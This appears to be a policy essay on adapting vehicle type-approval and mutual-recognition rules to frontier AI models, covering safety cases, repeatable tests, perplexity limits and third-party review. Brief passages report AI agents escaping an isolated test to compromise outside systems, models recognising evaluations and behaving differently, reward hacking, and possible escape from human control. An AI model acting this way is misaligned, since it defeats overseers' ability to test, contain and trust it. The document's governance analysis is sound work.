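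Whether an incident must be reported can also depend on definitions. Suppose the car stops exactly as planned, but just past a blind bend. SAE pointed out that the text did not require a report when a car reached a mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place, and did not define an unsafe place, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). In July 2026 the experts revised the guidance so that a failure includes not reaching a safe state in the way the safety case describes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that they removed the passage on the choice of stopping place and left for the next phase of work cases where that choice may have contributed to a collision. If another driver hit the stopped car and someone was hurt, the injury would probably trigger a report anyway. But a hundred cars could stop past blind bends without a crash, and the authority might receive no reports under this heading, even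 though monitoring is largely meant to warn of such patterns.

### A conventional test for comparison

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012* (2012), which covers emergency braking in lorries and buses, contains good examples of ordinary vehicle tests. In one, a lorry drives at 80 km/h towards a stationary target, which must be a mass-produced saloon car or a soft object that resembles one. Under the stricter of two approval levels, the lorry has to warn the driver and then slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. In another, the lorry passes between two parked cars at 50 km/h and fails if it brakes or sounds a warning. A competent laboratory can run both tests in about a day, and a second laboratory should get the same result.

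WP.29 carried this style of rule over to automated driving in Regulation No. 157, which at first covered only motorway-type roads at up to 60 km/h. When another car cuts in, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision, measured as that car enters the lane, is greater than

v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the difference between the two cars' speeds. The formula assumes braking at 6 m/s². While the faster car brakes down to the other's speed, it closes a distance of v²/12, and dividing that by v gives the first term. The 0.35 seconds allows for a delay before full braking. If the automated car is doing 60 km/h and the other 40 km/h, v is 5.6 m/s and the threshold is about 0.8 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 metres. So if a car cuts in 5 metres ahead, holds its speed and moves across visibly enough beforehand, the system has to avoid hitting it.

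This is clear, and the manufacturer knows before the test what it has to achieve. It works because few kinds of event occur on a motorway at low speed. On a city street the other party may be a cyclist, a delivery robot or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and nobody can realistically write a formula for each combination. A manufacturer can also tune a system to pass a known test, and a learned system could do very well on the test track but fail on a slightly different street.

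A safety case covers more because the manufacturer has to look for the hazards of its own design, including ones that the regulation's drafters in Geneva have not thought of. It also copes better with new technology, since a company that drops lidar can write a new argument without waiting for a new regulation. But the result depends on its assessors. Two authorities could read the same safety case and disagree, with no measurement to settle the matter, and an authority with few specialists may accept whatever a large manufacturer submits. The manufacturer also chooses the claims and most of the evidence, so it has many opportunities to leave out an unfavorable result.

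Safety cases and tests can work together. GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* describes a method China presented to WP.29's working party for testing whether an ADS obeys traffic law. It uses 12 core driving tasks and 398 evaluation criteria in simulation, on closed sites and on real roads. Passing would not prove that a car was safe, but a manufacturer would find it hard to explain away a failure, even with a well-written safety case. That is a good reason to include a set of minimum tests in any rule of this type.

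### Whether the rules leave too much to judgement

Carmakers objected mainly that a manufacturer cannot tell when it has done enough. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wrote that the human-driver benchmark had no objective measurement criteria. It also wrote that manufacturers had to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations with no indication of how many scenarios would suffice, which in effect made the test space infinite. It called the statement that driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions" an unachievable standard, and claimed that no jurisdiction had the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft expected.

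The Alliance supported adopting the GTR but had an interest in weakening the checks. It opposed government review of safety cases before sale in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and wanted companies to be allowed to use their own staff as independent reviewers. Both requests would leave even more to the manufacturer's judgement.

Consumer Reports, which has no such interest, made much the same complaint about the benchmark, calling the comparison with a human driver foundational but insufficient without objective criteria. Since the two organizations have such different aims, the fault they both found is probably real. Consumer Reports proposed the opposite remedy to the Alliance's, however. It wanted every safety case independently assessed, so that it does not become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether the car is safe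 enough.

Some of the problems are drafting errors. In September 2026 the United Kingdom gave the expert group a paper on mismatches in Regulation No. 185, where some requirements have no specific assessment provision and some assessment provisions have no corresponding requirement. It asked whether the assessment section should be kept, changed or removed. Such errors are normal in a long new regulation, but these affect the part that specifies what an authority should check.

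The regulators' main response is the guidance and interpretation document, which explains the requirements, gives examples of suitable evidence and is meant to help different authorities reach similar decisions. The experts dealt with nearly 60 requests for changes to it in July 2026, and the working party sent a version dated 13 November to WP.29, GlobalAutoRegs reports, with adoption planned for March 2027. Workshops co-chaired by Canada, France and Japan began in October so that authorities and manufacturers could compare how they apply the rules.

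That should help with consistency, but the document introduces no new obligations (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), and it deliberately leaves open the central question of which method to use to measure a careful driver. Some of its provisions may even be weaker than a reader would expect. A July proposal on staff training replaced the expectation that a company actively develop and maintain competence with a focus on whether training plans exist and are maintained. An auditor can easily confirm that a plan exists, but having one does not ensure that staff are competent.

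A better defence of the open wording is that the numbers do not exist yet and the monitoring could produce them. The European Commission has studied "safety performance indicators", which include near misses as well as crashes. Near misses are useful because there are more of them. The American data in the study contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance separated crashes from normal driving fairly well. Comparing it in one randomly chosen record of each would correctly identify the crash about 88 percent of the time. The study does not show that a fleet with worse readings goes on to have more crashes, which a regulator would need to know before setting a limit.

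Monitoring can measure crash rates only if manufacturers also report how far their vehicles drive. Consumer Reports therefore urged NHTSA, the American road safety agency, to require them to report the miles driven with the automated driving system switched on.

In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the advocacy director of the motoring federation FIA called WP.29's rules the beginning of an evolving framework "rather than the definitive validation of this technology". That seems right. The rules' reliance on judgement is a serious weakness if authorities stop here, but it is defensible in a first version because a false number would have been worse than having no number.

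### WP.29's separate work on AI

The ADS rules are technology-neutral. They apply equally to a car that follows hand-written instructions and to one driven by a neural network, and they contain no requirements specific to AI. WP.29 has addressed AI separately, starting with general considerations on AI in road vehicles in 2024.

An informal working group on AI now continues this work. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group has collected literature on safety systems that use AI, drawn up terms and definitions, and listed uses of AI in vehicles. Its main product will be a reference document, due to go to WP.29 as a formal working document in June 2027. The document will not be binding, but shared definitions would make later rules easier to write.

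The most difficult problem is the end-to-end system, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to deciding how to drive. In older designs, separate components detect objects, predict their movements and plan a route, so after a crash an investigator can often find the component that went wrong. Japan told the ADS group in October 2026 that end-to-end systems can respond more flexibly and need less detailed maps, which makes them cheaper to deploy. It was also concerned that it is hard to see how the model reaches decisions, to reproduce its behaviour and to find the root cause of an accident.

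All three weaken a safety case. In the lidar example, the argument depended on the car detecting the fault and then switching to a planned response. An end-to-end model may have no identifiable step where either happens, so the manufacturer would have to rely almost entirely on test results. Japan suggested that the group identify the issues, discuss whether these systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the text. Many such cars may already be on the road by the time that process ends.

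Later in October the Netherlands proposed to the AI group that manufacturers should have an AI management system alongside the ones they already need for safety, cyber security and software updates. It would cover training data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring. One advantage, according to the Dutch presentation, is that regulators would need neither special test procedures for AI products nor a new approval for each model update. This would save a lot of work, but retraining can change a model's behaviour in situations the developer did not mean to affect, and an audit of the developer's procedures would not necessarily catch that. An authority could at least require the developer to rerun a fixed set of safety tests after every update and report any results that got worse.

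### Machine learning in aircraft

Aviation regulators set a much stricter requirement. For large airliners, a failure that would destroy the aircraft must be extremely improbable, which regulators usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. Test flights cannot show that software meets this requirement, for the same reason that a robotaxi company cannot demonstrate a low death rate before launch, so aviation also relies on rules for how software is developed. Under the DO-178C standard, developers trace software requirements down to the code and back, and for the most critical software they must show that their tests exercised every decision in the code.

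Neural networks do not fit this method. A requirement such as "detect a runway in haze" does not correspond to particular lines of code, because the behaviour is spread over millions of numbers set during training. A test can run every line of a network's code and reveal almost nothing about how it will handle an unfamiliar image.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with what it calls learning assurance, which moves part of the scrutiny from the code to the data and training. The developer defines the operating conditions, shows that the data represent them, keeps separate data for testing, and provides evidence that the model will perform well on inputs it has not seen. EASA's 2024 concept paper applied this to systems that assist a pilot or work as a team with one, and left more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025 the agency began consulting on a formal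 regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI.

The US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap in 2024 that separates AI that stops learning before it enters service from AI that keeps learning in use. It treats the first as the easier case, because an inspector can at least examine the same model that will fly, and recommends gaining experience on lower-risk uses. Since 2019, SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have worked together on ARP6983/ED-324, a process standard for aircraft systems that contain machine learning.

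EASA's approach demands more than the ADS rules in one important respect, because the agency asks directly whether the training data match the conditions in which the system will operate. A car manufacturer might cover this in its safety case, but the ADS rules largely let the manufacturer decide how to structure that case. Vehicle regulators have been bolder about what they will consider approving. Regulation No. 185 allows a learned system to have complete control of a car with no human ready to take over, while aviation is starting with systems that support a pilot. This is partly because a car in difficulty can usually stop at the side of the road.

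## Deciding what would be approved in a general-purpose AI model

A company that applies for a robotaxi approval has to state where, when and how fast the car may drive, and its safety case covers only those conditions. The developer of a general-purpose AI model cannot specify the conditions of use as precisely, because customers will find uses the developer did not foresee. The authority would still have to specify what it is approving, which could be the trained model, the complete system that customers use, the developer's way of managing safety, or a single use.

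### The trained model and the system around it

A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. In one way it suits type approval better than a car does, because every copy of the file is identical, while cars from the same production line differ slightly. An authority could compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, which anyone could use to check whether a copy matches the approved version.

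The authority would run the model through a set of tasks, without its usual filters, to find out what it can do. The results depend on what the testers connect to it. A model that can only write text might describe how to break into a company's network, but the same model with a command line, internet access and two days to keep trying might break in. If the authority approves only the model, it has no control over what others later build around it.

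Deciding when a change should require a new approval is also hard. The hash changes even if the developer only corrects the model's spelling of Welsh place names, which would hardly justify a six-month procedure. But a small amount of extra training can also stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, and the size of the change to the weights does not show whether this has happened. The rule would probably have to require the developer to rerun the tests after any further training, and to apply again if the results moved by more than a set amount.

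Most customers use the model's weights only as part of a larger system, which includes the developer's standing instructions to the model, filters on requests and answers, tools such as a web browser, and monitoring for suspicious accounts. An authority could test the whole system by trying to get past its safeguards as a criminal would. This would tell it more about the product the public uses than testing the weights alone.

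Developers change these systems all the time, which makes it hard to define what has been approved. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when those no longer hold. The US Food and Drug Administration has another partial solution for medical AI. It can authorize a maker's plan for future changes, including how the maker will test them, so that changes within the plan need no new application. This approach would work for a retuned filter, but less well for a new tool whose uses nobody can list in advance.

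Safeguards also protect people only while the developer runs the system. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filters, and a developer's own staff may use a version with fewer restrictions.

### The developer and the single use

WP.29's automated driving rules already require an authority to certify the manufacturer's safety management as well as the vehicle. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have frontier AI audits cover the whole company. They argue that risk comes from the combination of software, computing hardware and the way a company makes decisions, and that a model can do harm even if no outsider uses it. Auditors would examine, for example, who can copy the weights and who can overrule a safety team that wants to delay a release. They would reassess the company at regular intervals and after events such as a serious incident or a major new model.

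Approving the company covers theft and internal use of a model, which approving the product misses. But a well-run company can still train a dangerous model, and auditors see mostly what the company shows them. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out deception by the company about something important. They think neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

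Approving a single use is the most familiar option. A medical regulator can check whether a system finds tumours on chest scans by testing it on scans with known diagnoses. The supplier would have to apply again if it wanted the system used for bone fractures, or if it replaced the underlying model. Existing regulators can do this work, and they are probably the right ones to handle ordinary errors in medicine, lending or recruitment.

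Approving a model one use at a time can miss abilities that no applicant would seek approval for, such as writing malware, which a hospital regulator has no reason to look for. Regulators would also find the same defect repeatedly. Roberts and Ziosi point out in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that biases a language model absorbs from its training data reappear in the systems that others build on it. Twenty regulators might each find such a bias in a different product, but none would have authority over the company that could correct it in the original model.

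For the most serious risks, it would be best for regulators to approve the developer's safety management, with test results and a safety case for each major model as part of the evidence. Aviation regulators make a similar division, certifying an aircraft type and, separately, the airline that flies it. A frontier developer usually does both jobs, since it builds the model and runs it.

### Danger before the first sale

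A badly designed headlamp does no harm in a warehouse, so an authority risks little by waiting to assess it until the maker wants to sell it. Waiting is much riskier with a frontier model, because thieves can steal the weights as soon as they exist and the developer normally uses the model before its customers do.

In November 2026 Anthropic's strongest model was an unreleased one that it used internally. The model scored 186.3 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, while Claude Fable 5.2, its best public model, scored 179.4. These figures appear in a Chinese account of Anthropic's data, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Developers increasingly use such models to build their successors. In September OpenAI admitted that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems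 do the research that makes AI more capable (Fortune, 2026).

A serious incident has already happened without a sale. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents left a test that was supposed to be isolated and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026), OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking ability and had relaxed some of their usual restrictions to do so. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). A regulator would probably require this kind of capability test before approving a model, so the rule would also have to cover how developers run the tests.

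There is no model to test at the start of training, so instead of moving a single check forward, the authority could spread its checks over the model's development. It might inspect the developer's security before training begins, get an early estimate of the model's ability partway through, require tests for dangerous capabilities before most of the staff get access, and examine the public safeguards before release. This would be closer to the ongoing supervision of a nuclear plant than to the one-time approval of a product such as a headlamp.

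### When the weights are public

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Outside researchers can then study a model closely, and a hospital or small company can run it without depending on a supplier. But publishing the weights also removes most of an authority's power to correct a mistaken approval.

If a robotaxi turns out to be unsafe, its manufacturer can update the fleet, and the authority can withdraw the approval and take the cars off the road. A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can add a filter or switch the model off the same day. If the weights have been published, the developer can offer a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. An authority could order large hosting sites to delete the old file and forbid companies to sell services that use it. Copies on private computers and in other countries would remain, and their owners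 could remove the safeguards with modest extra training.

An authority would have to treat publishing a model's weights as irreversible. It would need to test the model as a malicious user might alter it, with the safeguards removed and extra training in a dangerous subject. Even these tests would not account for better tools and training methods that appear after publication. As a cautious compromise, the authority could first let the developer offer the model through its own servers for some months, then decide whether to approve publishing the weights once there is a record of how people use the model.

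### What a repeatable test needs

Two laboratories can repeat the EU's emergency braking test because the rule fixes the conditions and the pass mark. An equivalent test of an AI model has to fix the version of the model, its instructions and tools, how much computing it may use and how many attempts it gets. The laboratories also need questions that the developer has not used in training and a common way to score the answers. They need enough trials to catch rare failures, and some reason to think that the score predicts harm.

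Fixing the conditions mostly requires care and access, and joint testing by government institutes has made some progress on it. Rare failures are harder to find. Suppose a model's safeguards fail once in every 1,000 attempts to get instructions for a weapon. A laboratory that tries 100 times will see no failure in about 90 percent of cases (0.999 to the power of 100). It would need about 3,000 tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. A laboratory or an attacker can use a computer to send 3,000 short requests in an hour. If each trial is a task that takes an agent two days, few laboratories could run that many.

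Tests also become less useful for comparing models as scores approach the maximum. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, was once a standard measure of language models. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent when the test came out in 2020, GPT-4 later scored 86.4 percent, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93 percent by answering correctly. If a treaty had set a threshold on this test in 2023, the threshold could hardly have distinguished between leading models by 2025.

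A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this "evaluation awareness" may be more common than the company believes. Vehicle regulators had a similar problem with Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model can learn similar behavior in training without anyone intending it, in which case an investigator could not find a line of code responsible for it.

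Test scores predict harm better for some dangers than for others. If a model can break into a realistic copy of a company network, it can probably break into some real ones. There is no comparable test for whether a model would try to escape human control. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring this, and that it is hard to tell whether developers have just trained their models to do well on the alignment benchmarks they report. In 2026 an authority could require tests of several dangerous capabilities with reasonable confidence, but it would have little basis for setting a pass mark on how a model tends to behave when it is not being monitored.

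### OpenAI's proposal to limit capability

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under their proposal, developers could pass each limit only after showing that they had sufficient safeguards. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in a piece with the same title, called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

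Eight days earlier, the company's chief scientist had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token. Suppose a passage has three tokens, and the model gave the correct one a probability of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8. The probability of the whole passage is the product, 1/64. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the three probabilities:

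perplexity = (1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8)^(−1/3) = 64^(1/3) = 4

On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A lower number means better predictions. Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of this number, here about 1.39, and call it the pretraining loss.

OpenAI measured its models' log-perplexity on its own internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). 机器之心 gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released by November. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity has fallen from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers commit not to cross a common limit until they reach a definite milestone in monitoring AI, such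 as a successor to the current tools that look for signs of trouble in a model's written reasoning (quoted in full in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026).

Perplexity is attractive to a regulator because it is a single number, it has not hit a ceiling as MMLU did, and a developer can measure it before the later stages of training. A regulator could also treat a fall in perplexity as a warning of abilities that nobody has written a test for.

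But perplexity depends on how a company divides text into tokens. Suppose another developer's software cuts the same passage into six shorter tokens, and its model also gives the whole passage a probability of 1/64. Its perplexity is 64^(1/6), or 2. The two models predicted the text equally well, yet the one with shorter tokens appears far closer to the limit. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they would have this problem. A regulator could solve it by calculating the score per character, on a shared text that no developer had seen. OpenAI's private code cannot be that text, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company admits its test set is small.

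### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing his company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The most serious is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training rewards the better attempts. 机器之心 reproduces the scores of four OpenAI models on Anthropic's capability index:

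| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

Kaplan also argues that developers could easily game the measure by changing how they finish pretraining, so that the loss looks worse but the final product is no weaker. Customers don't pay for low perplexity, so nobody outside the company would notice. To look worse on a general capability index, a company would have to sell a worse model or lie about its results.

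Finally, Kaplan fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he considers more dangerous because a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. He cites misalignment scores from automated audits of four Claude models, where lower is better. The scores fall from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence because it covers only four models from one company, and Kaplan concedes that Fable 5.2 also showed the most evaluation awareness, so it may have scored well partly because it recognized the test. Some evidence also supports Pachocki's worry that models with lower perplexity will be harder to monitor. OpenAI found that its models can do a wider range of tasks without written reasoning as the loss falls.

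Outside evidence suggests that a limit on perplexity would slow progress without stopping it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov regards as far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The finding also suggests that later training methods could get considerably more out of an old model, which makes it riskier to approve the release of weights.

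This evidence suggests that perplexity would be a poor legal limit but a useful early warning. Kaplan similarly proposes keeping it as an early warning and adding capability scores taken after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. None of these directly measures how far a model exceeds human ability, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit.

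Legislators have a similar problem when they use computing power to decide which models to regulate. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 computing operations in training as a threshold for their frontier AI duties. According to 机器之心, most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed less than that, including some that were the most capable of their time. Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25.

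### METR's attempt to confirm a safety claim

A safety claim is difficult to check even when the developer cooperates. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic presents an argument in the form of a safety case that catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, was unlikely. Its claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment it considers more plausible.

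METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Such a review can find gaps in the reasoning, but the reviewers have to take the developer's evidence largely on trust. Anthropic lists several ways its argument could fail in the public version of the report. The models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, and their capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Misalignment that appears only in certain contexts might also be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects.

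An authority could hardly grant lasting approval on these grounds. If capabilities and tendencies can change suddenly with scale, the developer would need a new argument for each larger model. The missing lidar in the robotaxi example was much easier to test, since an inspector can disconnect the sensor and watch what happens. Researchers can deliberately train a misaligned model and see whether their methods expose it, and Anthropic's report draws on such experiments. Success shows that the methods find faults like the planted ones, but a fault that arises by accident may look different.

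Outside evaluators are starting to get better access. The terms of the October review allowed Anthropic to veto publication or remove passages, though it removed nothing. From 15 October, six METR staff received almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

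Even with better access, reviewers may not be able to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR received extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research. A binding rule would require a clearer finding than "plausible", because a developer's right to continue might depend on it.

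### How early to standardize

Roberts and Ziosi, both at Oxford, conclude that traditional standards bodies should not set standards for frontier AI. They interviewed 50 experts about standards for fairness in language models. The interviewees respected the International Organization for Standardization, the International Electrotechnical Commission and the ITU for their procedures and broad membership. But they also said that these bodies work slowly on a fast-moving technology and struggle with value judgments, and that few organizations adopt their standards, partly because industry groups and government institutes publish competing guidance.

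The two authors therefore want standards bodies to govern well-established, "trailing-edge" issues and to partner with newer specialist organizations on "leading-edge" ones. For example, a formal standard might require a developer to test for bias, while a specialist group maintains the tests and replaces them as models change.

Fairness is an awkward case to generalize from, as Roberts and Ziosi acknowledge. Countries disagree about what is fair, and their discrimination laws differ. They probably disagree less about whether a chatbot should help someone make nerve gas. But tests for dangerous capabilities go out of date at least as fast as tests for fairness, so the argument for leaving the details to specialists still holds.

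The argument for setting standards earlier is that the worst accidents may happen at the frontier, and a standard that arrives after the technology has settled could be too late. Mink reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that Pachocki himself wants voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory, with auditors, governments or international bodies enforcing them. Cotra observes that companies do not make structured, standardized claims about risk that an outsider could verify. If standards come late and every developer keeps choosing its own format, there may be no comparable data in five years from which to derive a threshold.

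These positions are partly compatible, because governments can standardize the evidence before the pass mark. They could already agree on what developers must record, who may inspect the records and which incidents developers must report. Their rules could refer to a specialist body's current tests, as the Radio Regulations refer to ITU Recommendations. The weak point is the specialists' independence, since they need the companies' cooperation and sometimes their money. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs.

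### A rule for today and a rule that has to wait

A rule that governments could write now would apply to any developer whose training run passed 10^25 operations, or whose model came close to the leaders on an agreed capability index. It might say:

1. Before training, the developer must show that it can protect the weights, and outside specialists must have tried to steal them.
2. Before giving the model to staff beyond the testing team, the developer must run specified tests for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, with the filters off, and record the tools, computing budget and number of attempts.
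3. Independent evaluators must be able to repeat the tests and publish their conclusions without the developer's permission.
4. The developer must repeat the tests after further training or the addition of major new tools, and report any increase in dangerous capability.
5. The developer must report serious incidents within 72 hours, including those in internal use.
6. Before publishing the weights, the developer must let evaluators try to remove the safeguards and test what remains.

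An inspector could check every item. The authority would approve the developer's conduct and could refuse to let the developer proceed if it skipped a step, but the authority could not certify that the model was safe. Governments would also have to decide how much dangerous capability is too much. At first they would probably leave that to each authority's judgement, as they did with the careful driver standard.

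Rule-makers could not yet write a workable rule that "the model shall not attempt to escape human control, and the authority shall confirm this by test." Someone would first have to develop a test that exposes misalignment nobody deliberately introduced, in a model that may recognize it is being tested.

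## Deciding when to accept another country's approval

An AI developer with customers in 40 countries would not want 40 authorities each to inspect its security and test its safeguards by attacking them. Under mutual recognition, one authority would do this work and the other 39 would accept the result. The developer would save time, and countries with no AI specialists could rely on those that have them. But each of the 39 would be handing a safety decision to foreign officials it cannot instruct or dismiss. If those officials are careless, or go easy on a large local employer, every country that relies on them will accept a flawed assessment.

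### One approval under the 1958 Agreement

Suppose a carmaker develops new brakes for a car it will build in Spain and sell in Japan. It may seek approval from any country that applies the UN Regulation on brakes, and it chooses the Netherlands. Under the schedules in the European Commission's *Annex to the Council Decision* (2015), it can make only one application for each type of product, in one country. It sends drawings and a detailed description to the Dutch authority, which then picks the version of the car likely to do worst, perhaps the heaviest one with the smallest brake discs. If that version passes, the approval covers the others.

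A laboratory designated by the Dutch authority runs or supervises the tests. Assessors must first check the laboratory's skills and independence, then review their findings at least every three years. According to *The 58 Agreement* (2015), a guide by the international carmakers' association OICA, the laboratory can be foreign and can run the tests at the carmaker's own site. For some regulations, a carmaker with the right accreditation can itself act as the laboratory.

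If the new brakes have a feature that the regulation does not clearly cover, the Dutch authority has to tell the other authorities how it proposes to interpret the regulation and give them 14 days to reply. If they cannot agree, the question goes to the WP.29 working party responsible for the regulation. Without this step, each authority could gradually develop its own version of a common rule.

Before it grants the approval, the authority must also verify that the factory can keep making brakes like the ones tested. It can ask the Spanish authority to inspect the factory. After issuing the certificate, the approving authority reviews the factory's controls at least once every three years, and its inspectors may take brakes at random for testing.

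Under the treaty text published by the United Nations, Japan must then admit the car "without requiring any further testing, documentation, certification or marking". It can ask the Dutch for the information behind their decision. Authorities also share approvals through a database, which held about 132,000 approvals from 22 authorities in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Most of the treaty's 62 parties therefore probably rely on other countries' approvals much more than they issue their own.

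Countries seem to keep this promise most of the time. In March 2021 tyre makers complained that several countries were demanding extra paperwork for approved tyres. GlobalAutoRegs records that associations for car, motorcycle and parts makers supported the complaint but had not encountered the problem themselves. In response, WP.29 repeated the treaty's wording and invited countries to report obstacles.

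### What happens when the brakes are faulty

If Japanese inspectors find that the brakes do not meet the regulation, Japan notifies the Dutch authority, which must see that the carmaker corrects the fault. Because the fault concerns a technical requirement, the Dutch authority must also inform all the other parties immediately and keep them up to date. Meanwhile, once Japan has considered the effect on safety, it may prohibit the sale and use of the cars until the carmaker has fixed them. It must tell the treaty's secretariat if it does.

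The Dutch authority has three months to get the brakes into line with the rule. If it fails, it must withdraw the approval, either temporarily or for good. It can extend the deadline by up to three months if it gives the other countries its reasons, but an objection from any country applying the regulation stops the extension. (For faults in paperwork or in production controls, the limit is six months.)

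Japan can quickly ban the cars from its own roads, but it cannot cancel the Dutch approval. Unless other countries impose their own bans, they have to keep admitting the cars until the Dutch authority acts. If the Dutch authority thinks the brakes comply, the two governments have to negotiate, then take the dispute to the working party.

This procedure allows a ban on products that do not match the approved design or do not meet the regulation, but it does not clearly allow one on a product that meets every requirement and still turns out to be dangerous. That may be rare for brakes, but it could be the usual case for AI, since tests will miss dangers that nobody has thought of. The automated driving rules partly solve this by prohibiting unreasonable risk in general terms, so almost any serious danger breaches them.

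Accepting another country's approvals depends on authorities answering one another. In November 2023, Russia told WP.29 that some countries were avoiding production checks at Russian factories, which put those makers' approvals at risk, and were ignoring requests to confirm that approvals were genuine. GlobalAutoRegs' *Concerning nonfulfillment of the 1958 Geneva Agreement provisions by some Contracting Parties* (2023) records that Russia would stop accepting an approval if it got no confirmation within 30 days. The treaty remained in force between countries that no longer trusted one another and had largely stopped cooperating. An AI agreement that included rival powers could fail in the same way during a serious crisis.

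### Volkswagen and the test that everyone trusted

On 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating on diesel emissions tests with software that detected when a car was being tested. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

A European Parliament inquiry into car emission measurements published its findings in March 2017. An approval from one EU country was valid in all 28, and carmakers could choose which authority and laboratory to use. Gieseke and Gerbrandy (2017) explain in *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* that many of these choices had ordinary reasons, such as location or history, but carmakers could also look for low fees, fast processing or a flexible reading of the rules. Nothing effectively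 prevented a carmaker from trying a second authority after a refusal. Refusals were very rare in any case, because a carmaker that expected one would stop the process first.

Letting makers choose their approval authority can be risky even if every authority is fairly good. Suppose each of 28 authorities has a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving a particular defective car, and their mistakes are independent. A maker that applied to all of them would have a 76 percent chance of getting at least one approval (1 − 0.95^28). Real authorities tend to make the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower. The 1958 Agreement's limit of one application per type also reduces the risk, though a maker could probably change the design slightly and call it a new type.

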